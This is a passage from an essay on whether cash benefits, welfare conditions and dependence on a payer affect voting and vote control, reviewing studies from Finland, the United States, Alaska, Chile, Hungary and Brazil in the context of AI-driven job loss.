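- Head Start, a preschool program, gives parents a part in running their local center through councils.

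Bruch and colleagues found that parents who received cash welfare had 13% lower odds of voting than similar parents who did not. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so this would reduce a 50% chance of voting to about 46%. Welfare recipients also had 16% lower odds of belonging to a civic group, such as a church group or labor union. Public housing had no clear effect on voting or civic group membership. Head Start parents had 23% higher odds of belonging to a civic group but were not clearly more likely to vote. When the researchers analyzed all three programs together, the effect of welfare on voting was about the same size but no longer statistically significant, while its effect on civic group membership remained.

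Comparing states is more informative because they run the same program under different rules. Bruch and colleagues classified states as strict or lenient by their work requirements, time limits and penalties. In strict states, welfare recipients had 22% lower odds of voting and 31% lower odds of belonging to a civic group. In lenient states, welfare had no detectable effect on either. More generous benefits did not significantly offset the effect of strict rules, which suggests a government could not easily make up for harsh conditions by paying people more.

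Selection bias probably would not produce this pattern. Bruch and colleagues point out that tough rules should discourage the least motivated people from claiming, so the recipients in strict states should be more politically active. Instead, they were less active. The parents may still have differed in ways the survey missed. The survey also covered mostly young parents in big cities, so it cannot show how the same rules would affect a 55-year-old accountant who lost her job to AI.

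The political scientist Lawrence Mead predicts the opposite. He argues that many poor people lack the discipline that citizenship requires, and that welfare programs can help them acquire it by supervising them and enforcing work. The American findings contradict this, and British research mostly does too. Bussi, in a commentary for the magazine Social Europe, cites a British study that linked conditions on benefits to less civic participation. The study followed people over time, which makes it less vulnerable to selection bias than a single survey. Conditions reduced participation among lone parents on a means-tested benefit, but had largely positive effects among people on a disability benefit earned through contributions.

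Conditions can also increase political involvement when they bring people together. Some Latin American programs pay poor families on condition that they attend community meetings, go to health checks or send their children to school. Some studies of these programs found that the conditions made recipients more active, while others found that the programs had no effect on voting. Head Start also expects something of parents, but it gives them a say in return. A duty to attend meetings about a local AI system might therefore make recipients more active in a way that a work test would not.

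### How pensions made older Americans active

According to Campbell, Social Security, the American public pension, made older people more politically active. It gave them money and let them retire, which gave them free time. Because their living standards visibly depended on government, they had good reason to follow politics. It also gave them a shared identity as recipients, which made it worthwhile for interest groups to organize them. They then used their political influence to defend their pensions.

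Older Americans also became healthier and better educated over the same decades, which could account for some of the change. But Campbell found that Social Security's effects were strongest among low-income pensioners, who depend on it most. Better health and schooling would not obviously produce that pattern, which is the opposite of what the classical argument about dependence implies.

Old-Age Assistance, a 1930s American program, is a harder test than a pension that people feel they have earned, because it gave cash to destitute old people and required them to let caseworkers look into their private lives. By 1940 it reached about 24% of Americans aged 65 and over, while fewer than 3% received the new contributory pension. The federal government began matching state spending on the program in 1936, and some states expanded it much more than others. In *The Electoral Effects of Social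 Policy*, Ternullo used these differences between states to compare how turnout changed from 1932 to 1940 in counties with many old people and counties with few.

In counties with many old people, an average increase in the payment raised turnout in presidential elections by 0.93 percentage points. Paying more people had no detectable effect. Ternullo concludes that the size of the payment mattered more than the stigma of claiming it. Even a demeaning benefit can make people more politically active if it relieves enough hardship, and these payments could be large. In 1940, a couple who both received the usual maximum had $960 a year, which was above the poverty line of $884. The American welfare recipients whom Bruch and colleagues studied generally received too little to escape poverty, which may be one reason that study's results differed.

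Old-Age Assistance also hurt President Franklin Roosevelt electorally, although he had signed the law that expanded it. Ternullo explains that in Republican-leaning counties the program brought more elderly Republicans to the polls, and they voted against him. They did so even though they depended on a public payment and had to satisfy a caseworker. The evidence comes from county totals, so it cannot show how any one recipient voted, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that dependent people vote for whoever supports them.

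Gratitude can still influence voters for a while. Many American states add their own payment to the federal Earned Income Tax Credit, which supplements the income of low-paid workers. States introduced these payments at different times, and Rendleman and Yoder used those differences to estimate the payments' effects in *Do Government Benefits Affect Officeholders' Electoral Fortunes?* Governors who introduced a credit gained votes and approval, but the gains disappeared after the first few years. Voters may come to treat a payment as normal. That would be good for their independence, although they might still be afraid of losing the payment.

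### Losing a job

Losing a job can itself change people's political habits, so the benefits they receive afterward can only partly explain their behavior. They lose daily contact with colleagues, may lose touch with a union, and may have more urgent things to think about than an election. But they also have more free time and often more reason to be angry with the government.

The 27-point turnout gap between employed and unemployed Finns greatly overstates the effect of being out of work. Hirvonen and colleagues report turnout among people who were on basic unemployment benefits when the study began. Of those who then worked for more than nine months of 2017, 41% voted, compared with 34% of those who were unemployed for that long. That difference is only about 7 points, even though some of the people who found jobs were probably more politically active to begin with. Most of the 27-point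 gap must therefore come from something other than having a job that year, such as education or age, or perhaps the lasting effects of earlier unemployment. Aytaç, Rau and Stokes (2020) also put the reduction in turnout among unemployed people at about 7 points.

Although unemployed people tend to vote less, high unemployment can raise turnout in the electorate as a whole. Burden and Wichowsky (2014) found that American turnout rose by about one percentage point for every two-point rise in the unemployment rate. People who still have jobs may vote because they fear losing them, and parties may campaign harder on the economy. If AI put a third of workers out of a job, more people would be in the group that votes less, but unemployment would also become the main issue in every election. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, since these estimates come from much smaller changes in employment.

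### Paying unemployed Finns without conditions

Finland ran an experiment that avoids selection bias by choosing recipients at random. In January 2017 the government replaced the basic unemployment benefit of 2,000 people, drawn from about 175,000, with an unconditional income of €560 a month for two years. The amount was about the same as the benefit, but recipients no longer had to look for work and could keep all of it if they found a job. The comparison group stayed on the ordinary benefit and could lose it if they missed appointments or failed to apply for jobs.

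Hirvonen and colleagues matched recipients and the comparison group to official voting records, which are more reliable than asking people whether they voted. Turnout in the April 2017 municipal elections was 2.9 percentage points higher among recipients than in the comparison group, where it was 36%. But only some areas kept electronic voting records, so this estimate relies on 655 recipients, and the difference amounts to about 19 extra voters. The result is significant only at the 10% level, and the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 6 points.

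The effect was much clearer among marginal voters, who vote in some elections but not others. To identify them, Hirvonen and colleagues estimated how likely each person was to vote from characteristics such as age, education and income, and took the middle half. In this group, turnout was 6.5 percentage points higher among recipients than in the comparison group, or 8.4 points higher with a different method of estimating who was marginal. The researchers detected no effect on the quarter least likely to vote or the quarter most likely to vote. They had expected this pattern from earlier research on voter turnout campaigns, so it is less likely to be a chance result.

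Part of the effect lasted after the payments ended. In the national election of April 2019, four months later, marginal voters who had received the income were about 5 percentage points more likely to vote than those who had not. By the municipal elections of 2021, the difference had fallen to 3.3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

Removing the conditions seems to have mattered more to the result than adding money. Turnout did not rise among recipients who found jobs, although they gained the most financially because they kept the €560 on top of their pay. It rose by 5.4 points among those who were unemployed for more than nine months of 2017, who received about as much money as before. This evidence is weak, however, because the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

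A telephone survey near the end of the experiment supports the same explanation. Recipients trusted parliament, politicians and other people more than the comparison group did, and were more likely to feel they could influence society. The effect on trust in parliament would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 57th percentile. But only 28% of recipients and 20% of the comparison group answered the survey, and those who answered may not have been typical. Trust also increased among people who were unlikely to vote, yet they voted no more than before.

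The experiment did not remove every condition, because many recipients also claimed other benefits, such as a supplement for children, that required them to look for work. About 65% of recipients voluntarily drew up an employment plan with a caseworker in the first year, compared with 70% of the comparison group. A payment that ended all dealings with the employment office might have had a larger effect. Finland also has little stigma against people on benefits and registers voters automatically, so the same policy could have different effects in the United States.

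### Adding $1,000 a month in the United States

A larger payment had no such effect in an American experiment. Non-profit organizations gave 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports no effect on voting or other political participation. The results are precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the usual turnout gap between people with higher and lower incomes. Richer people vote more, but apparently not simply because they have more money at the time.

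OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, an account of the same experiment, combines surveys and official voting records with five rounds of interviews. Almost all recipients said the money had not changed their political participation. People who avoided politics said that it was too hostile or stressful, that they lacked the mental energy for it, or that they did not know enough. An extra $12,000 a year did little to remove these obstacles. One woman who became more active credited a politically active friend she had met while volunteering at a health clinic.

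The payments slightly improved recipients' opinion of their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the money. OpenResearch suggests that people who feel better about their own lives feel better about whoever is in office. There was also some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, and even to think that government programs should require it. If people on a guaranteed income reacted the same way, they might vote for the kind of benefit conditions that seem to discourage political participation.

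Recipients of large monthly payments from private organizations did not withdraw from politics, which is somewhat reassuring for people worried about dependence. But the organizations had promised to pay for three years, and nothing suggests that recipients expected to lose the money for their political views.

### Dividends in Alaska and casino payments in North Carolina

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on its oil revenue. The payment arrives about a month before election day, and its size changes from year to year. *Unconditional cash transfers & voter turnout* (James, Rivera and Smith, 2025) used these changes to estimate the dividend's effect on turnout. In elections for governor, a dividend 10% larger, or about $190 more, raised turnout by 1.4 percentage points, mostly among young and poor people. An earlier version, *Cash Transfers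 and Voter Turnout* (James, Rivera and Smith, 2022), found little evidence that the money raised turnout by making it easier to get to the polls. Instead, it seemed to make people with low incomes less apathetic.

Hirvonen and colleagues cite another study, which compared turnout in Alaska with turnout in the other states before and after the first dividend. It also found an increase of about 8 points in the simplest comparison and 18 points after adjusting for other differences between states. The larger figure is hard to believe for a single payment of $1,000. Alaska was also in an oil boom that brought in many new residents, and because only one state received the dividend, its effect is hard to separate from everything else that happened there. The estimates of James and colleagues do not rely on comparing Alaska with other states, but they cover few elections because Alaska elects a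 governor only every four years.

The timing of the dividend may matter as much as the money. A check that arrives in October could remind people of the state government shortly before an election. Voters may also care more about elections for governor because governors can influence the size of the dividend. A monthly basic income would lack the pre-election timing, but it would give people an even larger stake in who won.

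The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina began sharing casino profits with its adult members in the 1990s. The payments were unconditional and did not depend on need. Hirvonen and colleagues put them at about $4,700 a year. In *Show Them the Money*, Holbein, Akee and colleagues set out to study how this money affected voting across two generations. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, which published the results, reports that the payments had no effect on how often parents voted, whatever their previous income, but that children from the poorer families voted more when they grew up.

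Adults may already have settled political habits, while children who grow up with less hardship may do better at school or become more confident. The full political effect of a basic income might therefore not appear for 20 years, so it is risky to rely on short trials that find no harm. If a generation grew up without seeing any adult go to work, join a union or argue with a boss, the effects might not appear until its members reached voting age. The Cherokee children lived in a community where most adults could still work, so we cannot infer from their outcomes what would happen to such a generation.

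### Why the results differ

The payments in these studies differed in several ways at once:

| Program | Who paid | What recipients gained | Effect on turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old-Age Assistance | Federal and state governments | Larger payments, with strict tests of need | Up 0.93 points in counties with many old people |
| Finnish experiment | National government | Fewer conditions, about the same money unless they found work | Up 2.9 points on average, 6.5 to 8.4 among marginal voters |
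| American experiment | Non-profit organizations | $950 a month more than the comparison group | None detected |
| Alaskan dividend | State government | A yearly payment, larger in some years | Up 1.4 points in governor elections for each extra 10% |
| Cherokee casino payments | Tribe | A regular share of profits | None among parents, up among children from poorer families |

OpenResearch's explanation is that people respond politically when they believe the government is responsible for their income. This fits the finding that the non-profit payments had no effect while the Finnish and Alaskan payments had one. It would also mean that payments from an AI company would increase political participation less than public payments would. The Cherokee parents are only a partial exception, because their money came from the tribe rather than the state or federal governments they were electing.

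The conditions attached to payments explain some of the remaining differences. The Finnish experiment changed how the state treated people who already depended on it, while the American one added money but left recipients' dealings with benefits offices unchanged. If people avoid politics because officials have taught them that speaking up is useless, a payment from a charity would not change their minds. But conditions cannot explain all the differences, since Old-Age Assistance raised turnout despite its intrusive tests, and Alaska's payments had no conditions to remove.

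The recipients also differed. Hirvonen and colleagues found an effect only among people who sometimes vote, and a study with few such people would have found little effect. James and colleagues found the largest effects among young and poor Alaskans, but the American experiment also chose people with low incomes, so poverty alone does not predict who will respond.

The studies may disagree less than they appear to. The average effect in Finland could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 6 points, and the American experiment ruled out a large effect more firmly than a small one. If a payment typically raised turnout by about 1 point, both experiments could easily have produced their results. The evidence would still count against the fear that public payments make people passive, because none of the five programs in the table reduced turnout. The exceptions are programs with harsh conditions,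 such as American welfare in strict states, and an older Alaskan program, where a small study found that elderly residents who received cash before the 1976 election were less likely to vote.

### A society in which most people live this way

No study has tracked people who moved from wages to an equal state income while everyone around them did the same. Retirement is the closest comparison for individuals, and pensioners remain very active politically. But they formed their political habits over decades of work, and often still belong to the unions, churches or clubs they joined then. A 25-year-old who had never had a job would have to acquire these habits and ties some other way.

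An experiment that pays a few thousand people also cannot change the organizations around them. Bruch and colleagues note that poor Americans vote less partly because parties seldom try to win their support and few civic groups or unions recruit them. If most people lost their jobs, unions would lose most of their members, and workplaces would no longer bring together people with different opinions. These losses would affect people whether or not their payments came with conditions. The experiments could not measure such effects because recipients and the comparison group lived among the same unions and parties.

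The history of Social Security gives some reason to expect recipients of a basic income to form new organizations, because they would be an even larger group with a common interest than pensioners were. But pensioners organized mainly to protect their pensions, and basic income recipients might likewise care more about the payment than about AI.

### Political activity beyond voting

Overseeing AI requires more from citizens than voting. Researchers often study turnout because officials record who voted, but voting takes little time and the ballot is secret. Investigating an AI system takes far more time and knowledge. In the American experiment, people who received an extra $1,000 a month still said politics was too stressful or too hard to follow. The Finnish experiment could not show whether people would use extra free time for politics, because recipients who stayed unemployed put about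 as much effort into looking for work as the comparison group did.

Trust is also an uncertain measure of citizens' ability to oversee a government. The Finnish recipients' greater trust in parliament may have encouraged them to vote, since people who think politicians never listen have little reason to choose between them. But citizens also need enough suspicion to ask how a ministry uses AI and to doubt the answer. A payment that made people more willing to vote but less willing to question officials could raise turnout while weakening oversight. The American recipients' warmer feelings toward governors who had done nothing for them are a small sign that this could happen, although their general trust in government did not change.

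Some of these studies measured more than voting. Bruch and colleagues asked about demonstrations and membership in political groups, and Soss came closest to the question by asking clients how they saw their dealings with the agencies that paid them. But none of the cash studies recorded what recipients did when they had a serious complaint against the payer, which is when, according to the classical argument, dependence should matter most. Turnout records would count a tenant who votes in every election but is too afraid to criticize the housing office's AI system as fully active.

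## Can whoever pays people's income control their votes?

Turnout records also can't show whether people chose freely whom to vote for. A Chilean farm worker in the 1950s might have voted in every election because his landlord took him to the polling place and saw which party's ballot he asked for. Political scientists call it clientelism when people receive benefits in exchange for political support and lose them if they don't comply. Blackstone expected this to happen to any voter who depended on someone else for a living. Later research shows that it does happen, but that dependence alone isn't enough to cause it.

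### What a payer needs

Suppose a mayor tells a woman in a public works program that she will lose her place unless she votes for him. To control her vote, he must be able to decide who gets a place, learn how she voted or at least whether she turned out, and make her believe his threat. If a national office assigns the places by a fixed rule, he can't remove her. If the ballot is secret, she can promise him her vote and then support his opponent. And if he has never removed anyone, she may ignore the threat.

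Her expected monthly loss from voting against him is again the chance of losing the payment times the income she could not replace. Here that chance has three parts:

*d* × *m* × *c* × (*B* − *F*)

where *d* is the chance that he could stop her payment if he wanted to, *m* is how much likelier he is to count her as an opponent if she votes against him than if she votes for him, and *c* is the chance that he would punish someone he counted as an opponent. *B* and *F* are still the payment and her fallback income. Because the terms multiply, the loss is close to zero if any one of them is. The numbers in the table are invented.

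| Situation | *d* | *m* | *c* | *B* − *F* | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mayor has discretion and can see her ballot | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | $3,000 | $600 |
| The ballot is secret | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.5 | $3,000 | $30 |
| A fixed rule decides who gets paid | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.5 | $3,000 | $60 |
| The mayor rarely carries out threats | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 | $3,000 | $60 |
| She could earn $2,000 elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | $1,000 | $200 |

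In this example, a secret ballot protects her more than another source of income does, but the other income is the protection she would lose if AI took over paid work.

### Chilean landlords and the secret ballot

Until 1958 each Chilean party printed its own ballots, so anyone voting Socialist had to ask for a Socialist ballot. Many farm workers were *inquilinos*, who lived and worked permanently on a large estate. Only literate people could register to vote, so landlords taught inquilinos to sign their names, and went with them to vote on election day. Inquilinos were free to leave, but most would have been worse off as migrant laborers, so they feared expulsion.

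*Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson 2006) explains why landlords could supply these votes cheaply. A landowner can't watch his workers all day, so he pays them somewhat more than they could get elsewhere, and the fear of losing this extra pay, which economists call a rent, makes them work hard. Since he already pays the rent to get the work done, he can use the same fear to control their votes at little extra cost. A party that wanted the vote of a farmer with his own land would have to compensate him fully for voting against his preference. By this reasoning, a guaranteed income would give its payer even more power than a landlord's wages did if recipients had no other way to earn a living and the payer could stop it at will, because nearly the whole payment would be rent.

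In May 1958 Chile introduced a single official ballot that listed every party. Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 municipalities. The right-wing parties, which landowners traditionally supported, lost 30.3 percentage points in municipalities with more inquilinos (resident estate workers) than the median and 16.2 points in those with fewer. In the province of Colchagua their vote share fell from 70.2% to 22.5%. Municipalities with more inquilinos had voted more heavily for the right before the reform, but by 1965 they no longer did.

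During those eight years, the Christian Democrats also became a major party, and many more people registered to vote. Comparing municipalities controls for changes that affected the whole country equally, but Baland and Robinson's results are weaker when they let each province follow its own trend, and the effect was less clear in the 1961 election. Their follow-up study, which Bellemare quotes in *Land and Politics*, supports their explanation, though. Land prices fell by about 26% after the reform in areas where the inquilino system was strongest, apparently because buyers had been paying for the votes as well as the land.

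The new ballot hid only how people voted, and Baland and Robinson point out that employers can still threaten to fire union members or demonstrators.

### Employers in Russia and the United States

Secret ballots have not stopped employers from trying to influence elections. In *Political Machines at Work*, Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi surveyed Russian employers and workers around the 2011 parliamentary election and found that just under a quarter of employers had mobilized their staff politically. The employer survey covered top managers at 922 companies in 15 regional capitals, according to a summary by the Russian university HSE. Companies that relied on outside money were more vulnerable to pressure from the state, and this dependence was linked to political mobilization of their staff. A government can therefore try to influence voters through their employers, even when it doesn't pay those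 voters itself.

In later work, Reuter, Frye and Szakonyi argue that employers are probably better than party activists or local officials at delivering votes. This is plausible because a manager sees workers every day and already controls their pay. In a talk at the University of Oxford about surveys in eight low- and middle-income countries, Frye reported that mobilizing workers can raise turnout where officials have leverage over employers and employees. But it can also reduce support for the government among other voters, who widely consider it inappropriate.

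American employers also try to influence their workers' politics, though less often by threat. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez surveyed workers across the United States in 2015 and described the results in The American Prospect. About a quarter had received some political message from their employer, and around 7% of all workers had received one that made them uncomfortable or threatened economic retaliation, such as job losses or the closure of a plant. According to Hertel-Fernandez, many private employers could legally require staff to volunteer for a candidate's campaign and fire those who refused.

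*American Employers as Political Machines* (2017) found that employers' requests made workers much more likely to say they had taken part in politics around the 2014 election. Requests were most effective when they came with warnings of job loss. This evidence relies on workers' memories, and people who follow politics may be more likely to remember a political email from their boss. It is also more about political participation, which employers can often observe, than about how people voted.

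Being able to find another job probably helps people resist political pressure from their employer. Hertel-Fernandez argues in *Office Politics* that workers with less bargaining power are more likely to respond to their employer's political messages. The Economic Policy Institute's *Power and politics in the U.S. workplace* reports that 28% of workers who thought they could find a comparable job discussed politics with coworkers at least weekly, compared with 16% of those who thought it would be very difficult. Confident people may be more likely both to discuss politics and to expect to find another job, so having other job options may explain only part of the gap.

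### Mayors and public benefits in Hungary and Romania

Local politicians can make similar threats when they decide who gets public support. Just after Hungary's April 2014 parliamentary election, the political scientists Isabela Mares and Lauren Young surveyed 1,860 people in 93 rural communities. They used list experiments, which let people report something sensitive without admitting to it. Half the respondents might see a list of four harmless events and say how many they had experienced. The other half would see the same list plus a threat from the mayor. If the first group averaged 2.0 and the second 2.1, about 10% of people had received the threat, though nobody could tell which people.

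Mares and Young found that some Hungarian mayors had threatened to exclude people from workfare, a program of public jobs for the unemployed, if they voted for the wrong candidate. People in poor villages depended on these jobs, which made them easier to threaten. "The party controls the mayors and they control the distribution of benefits," Mares said of Fidesz, then the governing party, in ScienceBlog's *Study documents electoral corruption in Hungary*. Fidesz won 133 of the 199 parliamentary seats in 2014, but most Hungarians were not on workfare, so such threats can explain only part of that victory.

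In Romania, too, mayors and local officials have offered benefits to supporters and threatened to take them away from others. List experiments in Romania and Bulgaria have found that employers coerce their workers during elections.

National politicians can apply the same pressure to whole towns, so they don't need to see how individuals vote. Brollo and Nannicini (2012) compared Brazilian municipalities where an ally of the president had narrowly won or narrowly lost the race for mayor. In the years before elections, towns with allied mayors received about a third more discretionary money for infrastructure, mostly because the federal government penalized towns where an opponent had narrowly won.

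### A water tank that no politician could take away

In the dry north-east of Brazil, poor families often rely on local politicians in an emergency. *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues, 2022) reports that 21% of survey respondents there asked a candidate for private help in 2012, an election year. A third of the requests were for health care and a quarter for water. Politicians met about half of the requests and often favored people they had an established relationship with.

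Bobonis and colleagues tested what would happen if families needed this help less. They worked with a non-profit that built concrete cisterns beside homes, each holding up to 16,000 liters of rainwater or water from delivery trucks. The researchers divided 1,308 households into 425 neighborhood clusters and randomly chose which clusters would get cisterns, with no input from local politicians.

People in the chosen clusters were 3.0 percentage points (17%) less likely to ask a politician for private help. The whole effect came from people who talked to a local politician at least monthly outside campaigns, which the researchers took as a sign that they probably already had a clientelist relationship. These people were 10.9 points (38%) less likely to ask for help. The effect remained when the researchers left out requests for water, so families with a secure water supply also needed fewer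 favors of other kinds.

The cisterns also changed votes. Brazilian authorities assign each voter to an electronic voting machine and publish the totals for each machine. Bobonis and colleagues compared machines in the same building, some of which happened to serve more people from the chosen clusters. They estimated that people assigned to receive a cistern were 10.1 percentage points less likely to vote for a mayor running for re-election. This estimate is less direct than the one for requests because it comes from machine totals. In their response to a 2023 comment, Bobonis and colleagues say that other researchers have reproduced the study's results.

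A secret ballot protects voters less when they feel they must show whom they support. The voting machines keep votes secret, but a mayor still had some hold over these voters because many of them made their support visible. Nearly half of those surveyed wore a candidate's sticker or shirt, put a flag or banner on their house, or displayed such things at a rally. Politicians could later refuse help to people who had declared for a rival. Declarations became more common where rain was scarce, which suggests that some people showed support because they might soon need a favor.

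Each cistern cost about $1,000 and did not replace a family's income. The cisterns still seem to have made people noticeably more politically independent, perhaps because a mayor could not take them back or cut off the rain that filled them. This is encouraging for proposals to give people assets. But families with cisterns could still work, and a family whose labor nobody wanted would need assets that provided far more than water.

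### Paying by rule instead of discretion

These cases suggest that a payer's power depends heavily on whether payments are made by discretion, where someone chooses whom to pay, or by rule, where a law or formula determines who qualifies and how much they get. An official who dislikes a recipient has little say over a payment made by rule.

In 1997, Mexico replaced an anti-poverty fund that had been better at winning support for the governing party, the PRI, than at reducing poverty. The new program, Progresa, paid poor rural families an average of $35 a month, about a quarter of what they would otherwise have had, if their children went to school and the family attended medical checkups. Eligibility depended on fixed poverty criteria. A new agency ran the program without going through state governors, and budget rules banned expanding it in the six months before an election. Families received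 material stating that "no candidate is authorized to grant or withhold benefits under the program".

Mexico's government randomly chose which villages would join Progresa first, so that it could evaluate the program. In *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?*, De La O used this to study the 2000 presidential election. She found that joining early raised turnout by 7% and the PRI's vote share by 9%, while opposition parties lost no support. If recipients had been voting out of fear, some opposition supporters should have switched sides. She concluded that the program had brought out PRI supporters who might otherwise have stayed at home, and found no sign that the parties had targeted either group of villages in their campaigns.

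Even that gain may not have been real. Kosuke Imai, Gary King and Carlos Velasco Rivera reanalyzed the experiment in 2020 with corrected data and different statistical methods, and found no effect on support for the governing party. They also found no effect in their own large experiment on a Mexican health insurance program. Voters have little reason to reward a party for money they would receive however they voted, particularly when all the main parties support the program. On either analysis, Progresa did not win over voters who preferred another party.

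Brazil's Bolsa Família, a much larger program that also pays poor families if their children attend school, seems to have made some voters more independent of their mayors. *Cash transfers, clientelism, and political enfranchisement* (Frey, 2019) found that when local politicians could not influence the payments, the program reduced sitting mayors' electoral advantage and support for clientelist parties. More and better candidates also ran against the mayors.

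Frey compared municipalities, so the results can't show whether recipients themselves changed their votes. *Undermining Clientelism with Collective Confidence* (Phillips, 2025) compared recipients in 27 municipalities with similar people who had qualified but were still on the waiting list. When interviewers described an offer to buy their vote, 94% of recipients rejected it, compared with 79% of those waiting. Yet both groups were about equally likely to have voted for the mayor.

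The share of people in the municipality who received the money did matter. Where coverage was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of voting for the mayor were about 65% lower among people who did not receive Bolsa Família and 63% lower among recipients. A 65% fall in the odds would lower a 50% chance to about 26%. Phillips explains this as a coordination problem. People who vote against a powerful mayor may suffer for it if he wins, but they are safe if most of the town votes against him too. When recipients feel secure enough to oppose him, he is more likely to lose, which makes it safer for their neighbors to oppose him as well.

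The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on individual attitudes. Program coverage was not random, and 27 municipalities may differ in other ways that affect how people vote. Phillips's account also does not explain the cistern results. The trial built about 14 cisterns per municipality, far too few to change expectations about who would win in places that averaged 49,000 people.

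If Phillips is right, a universal income could make it safer for everyone to defy a local patron, because they would know their neighbors had something to live on. It would not give them the same confidence to defy whoever paid the income, who could threaten them all at once.

### How politicians use rule-based payments

People still have to apply a rule, and politicians can influence those people. Kerler and Araujo (2025), in *Distributive politics and asymmetric participation*, argue that even policies that appear to follow fixed rules leave governments some discretion in carrying them out. In a 2016 thesis on Bolsa Família, *The local political economy of conditional cash transfers in Brazil*, Frey found that mayors who could run for re-election were more likely to encourage families to understate their income to qualify. Voters rewarded those mayors, but a higher risk of federal audits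 greatly reduced the fraud.

Brollo, Kaufmann and La Ferrara (2017), in *The Political Economy of Program Enforcement*, studied penalties for families whose children missed too much school. Families first received a warning, then lost money after repeated absences. The last digit of a parent's identity number determined the day the family learned of a penalty, so some families found out in the week before the 2008 local elections and others in the week after. In areas where an unusually large share found out beforehand, mayoral candidates from the president's coalition did about one point worse.

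Politicians had reason to prevent such penalties. Brollo and colleagues found that families received fewer of them in election years where a mayor from the president's coalition could run again. This was mainly because schools misreported attendance, especially where politicians had appointed the principals. The leniency didn't threaten families, and they may have welcomed it, but principals with this discretion can also choose which families benefit.

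In the same study, people who had just lost money turned against the politicians they blamed, which limits how far a payer can control votes. Economy of Francesco's *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers* similarly reports that voters punished governments for lost benefits more clearly than they rewarded them for new ones. Threatening to cut payments is therefore most useful to a payer who never has to do it. Stopping payments to a large group before an election would probably lose more votes than it gained, as long as the ballot was secret and the count was honest.

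A party can also warn recipients that its opponents will abolish the whole program, without threatening anyone's individual claim or knowing how anyone voted. Recipients may believe the warning even when the program is well established. One weekend in May 2013, nearly a million Brazilians went to bank branches and other payment points because of a rumor that Bolsa Família was about to end. Such warnings are often ordinary campaigning, and sometimes they are true. In Mexico they would have been false, since the PRI lost the presidency in 2000 and the next government kept Progresa and extended it to towns and cities.

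A government's threat to stop paying people if it loses an election is weaker, because it would no longer control the payments after leaving office. A company that threatens to stop a town's dividend would still control the money whoever wins, and so would a national government trying to influence a local election.

### What AI could change

The research on vote control mostly describes landlords, managers and mayors, so claims about what AI would change are still largely conjecture. AI could reduce or increase discretion over who receives benefits. If software decided every claim according to a published rule, a mayor could no longer choose who got workfare, and a principal could not quietly forgive absences. But discretion would pass to whoever could change the software or decide whom it investigated. A ministry could order extra fraud checks in districts that supported the opposition and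 describe them as a neutral response to risk. Australia's automated Robodebt scheme shows how many people a single rule can reach. It had nothing to do with elections, but it wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients.

Automating benefits would leave fewer officials who could refuse an order, as automating policing would with police officers. The Hungarian and Brazilian schemes relied on mayors, officials and school principals, any of whom could have talked to a journalist or refused to take part.

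AI can infer people's political views from other data, which might weaken the protection that a secret ballot gives them. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and colleagues showed that a statistical model, given the Facebook likes of one American Democrat and one Republican, could tell which was which 85% of the time. Current systems can also read people's posts and recognize faces in photographs of a rally.

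However, a system can guess someone's opinions without observing her vote. Suppose it labels a woman an opponent because of her age, her friends and what she reads. The label stays the same whichever candidate she votes for, so she gains nothing by switching. In the formula, *m* for the vote itself is zero, no matter how accurate the guess about her views. She could gain by changing the data the system uses, for example by leaving a political group, no longer sharing articles about the government's use of AI, or putting up a flag for a party she dislikes. Inference from data would therefore threaten free speech and organizing more than it would threaten the secret ballot.

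The ballot is safest where people vote alone and officials count the votes in large batches. Phone photographs of completed ballots, voting at home in front of others, and results published for very small groups would give a payer better information about how people voted. AI could make such evidence easier to collect and compare, but monitoring would not have to be very sophisticated, since a landlord in Chile could do it by standing near the voting table.

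Threats might become more believable if people knew software would carry them out automatically. They could also become harder for outsiders to notice, since a chatbot could give each recipient a different hint instead of making a public speech. A payer that used such threats widely would still risk the sort of backlash Frye described. If it didn't punish anyone, people might stop believing the threats, and if it punished many, the payment records would show the pattern.

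Those records could also help citizens. Brollo and colleagues detected election-year leniency by comparing official attendance data with data on warnings. Independent auditors could similarly compare stopped payments in government and opposition areas, and AI would let them check every month instead of years later. They would need access to the records and the software's decision rules. A government or company that was punishing its critics would have good reason to refuse that access.

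## Do governments that do not need citizens' taxes or labor answer to them less?

Auditors can find out whether a government is cutting off payments to its critics only if the government has a reason to let them check. According to the leverage argument, it would have less reason if it no longer needed its citizens' taxes or work. Most of the evidence on taxes comes from oil-rich countries. Several of these are rentier states, which get most of their revenue from a resource such as oil and little from taxing their people.

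### How oil money can replace taxpayers

A ruler who gets $10 billion a year from a state oil company needs only the people who run the wells, many of whom may be foreigners, while raising the same sum in taxes means persuading or forcing millions of shopkeepers and workers to pay. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) describes how rulers with oil money tend to use it to keep taxes low and public spending high, which weakens the demand for democracy. They also tend to spend heavily on the armed forces, who stay loyal and silence opponents.

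This account, known as the rentier mechanism, mixes several causes. People who pay little tax have less to bargain with, but they may also be content, or afraid of the army. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, describes the further possibility that oil makes power more valuable and gives rulers more reason to keep it. Each of these causes would link oil to dictatorship, so even a firm link would not prove that untaxed citizens had lost their leverage.

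In an influential 2001 study of countries around the world, Ross found that those relying more on oil and mineral exports were less democratic. Many later studies found the same. According to Ross's review, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico made a successful transition to democracy between 1960 and 2008.

### Comparing each country with itself

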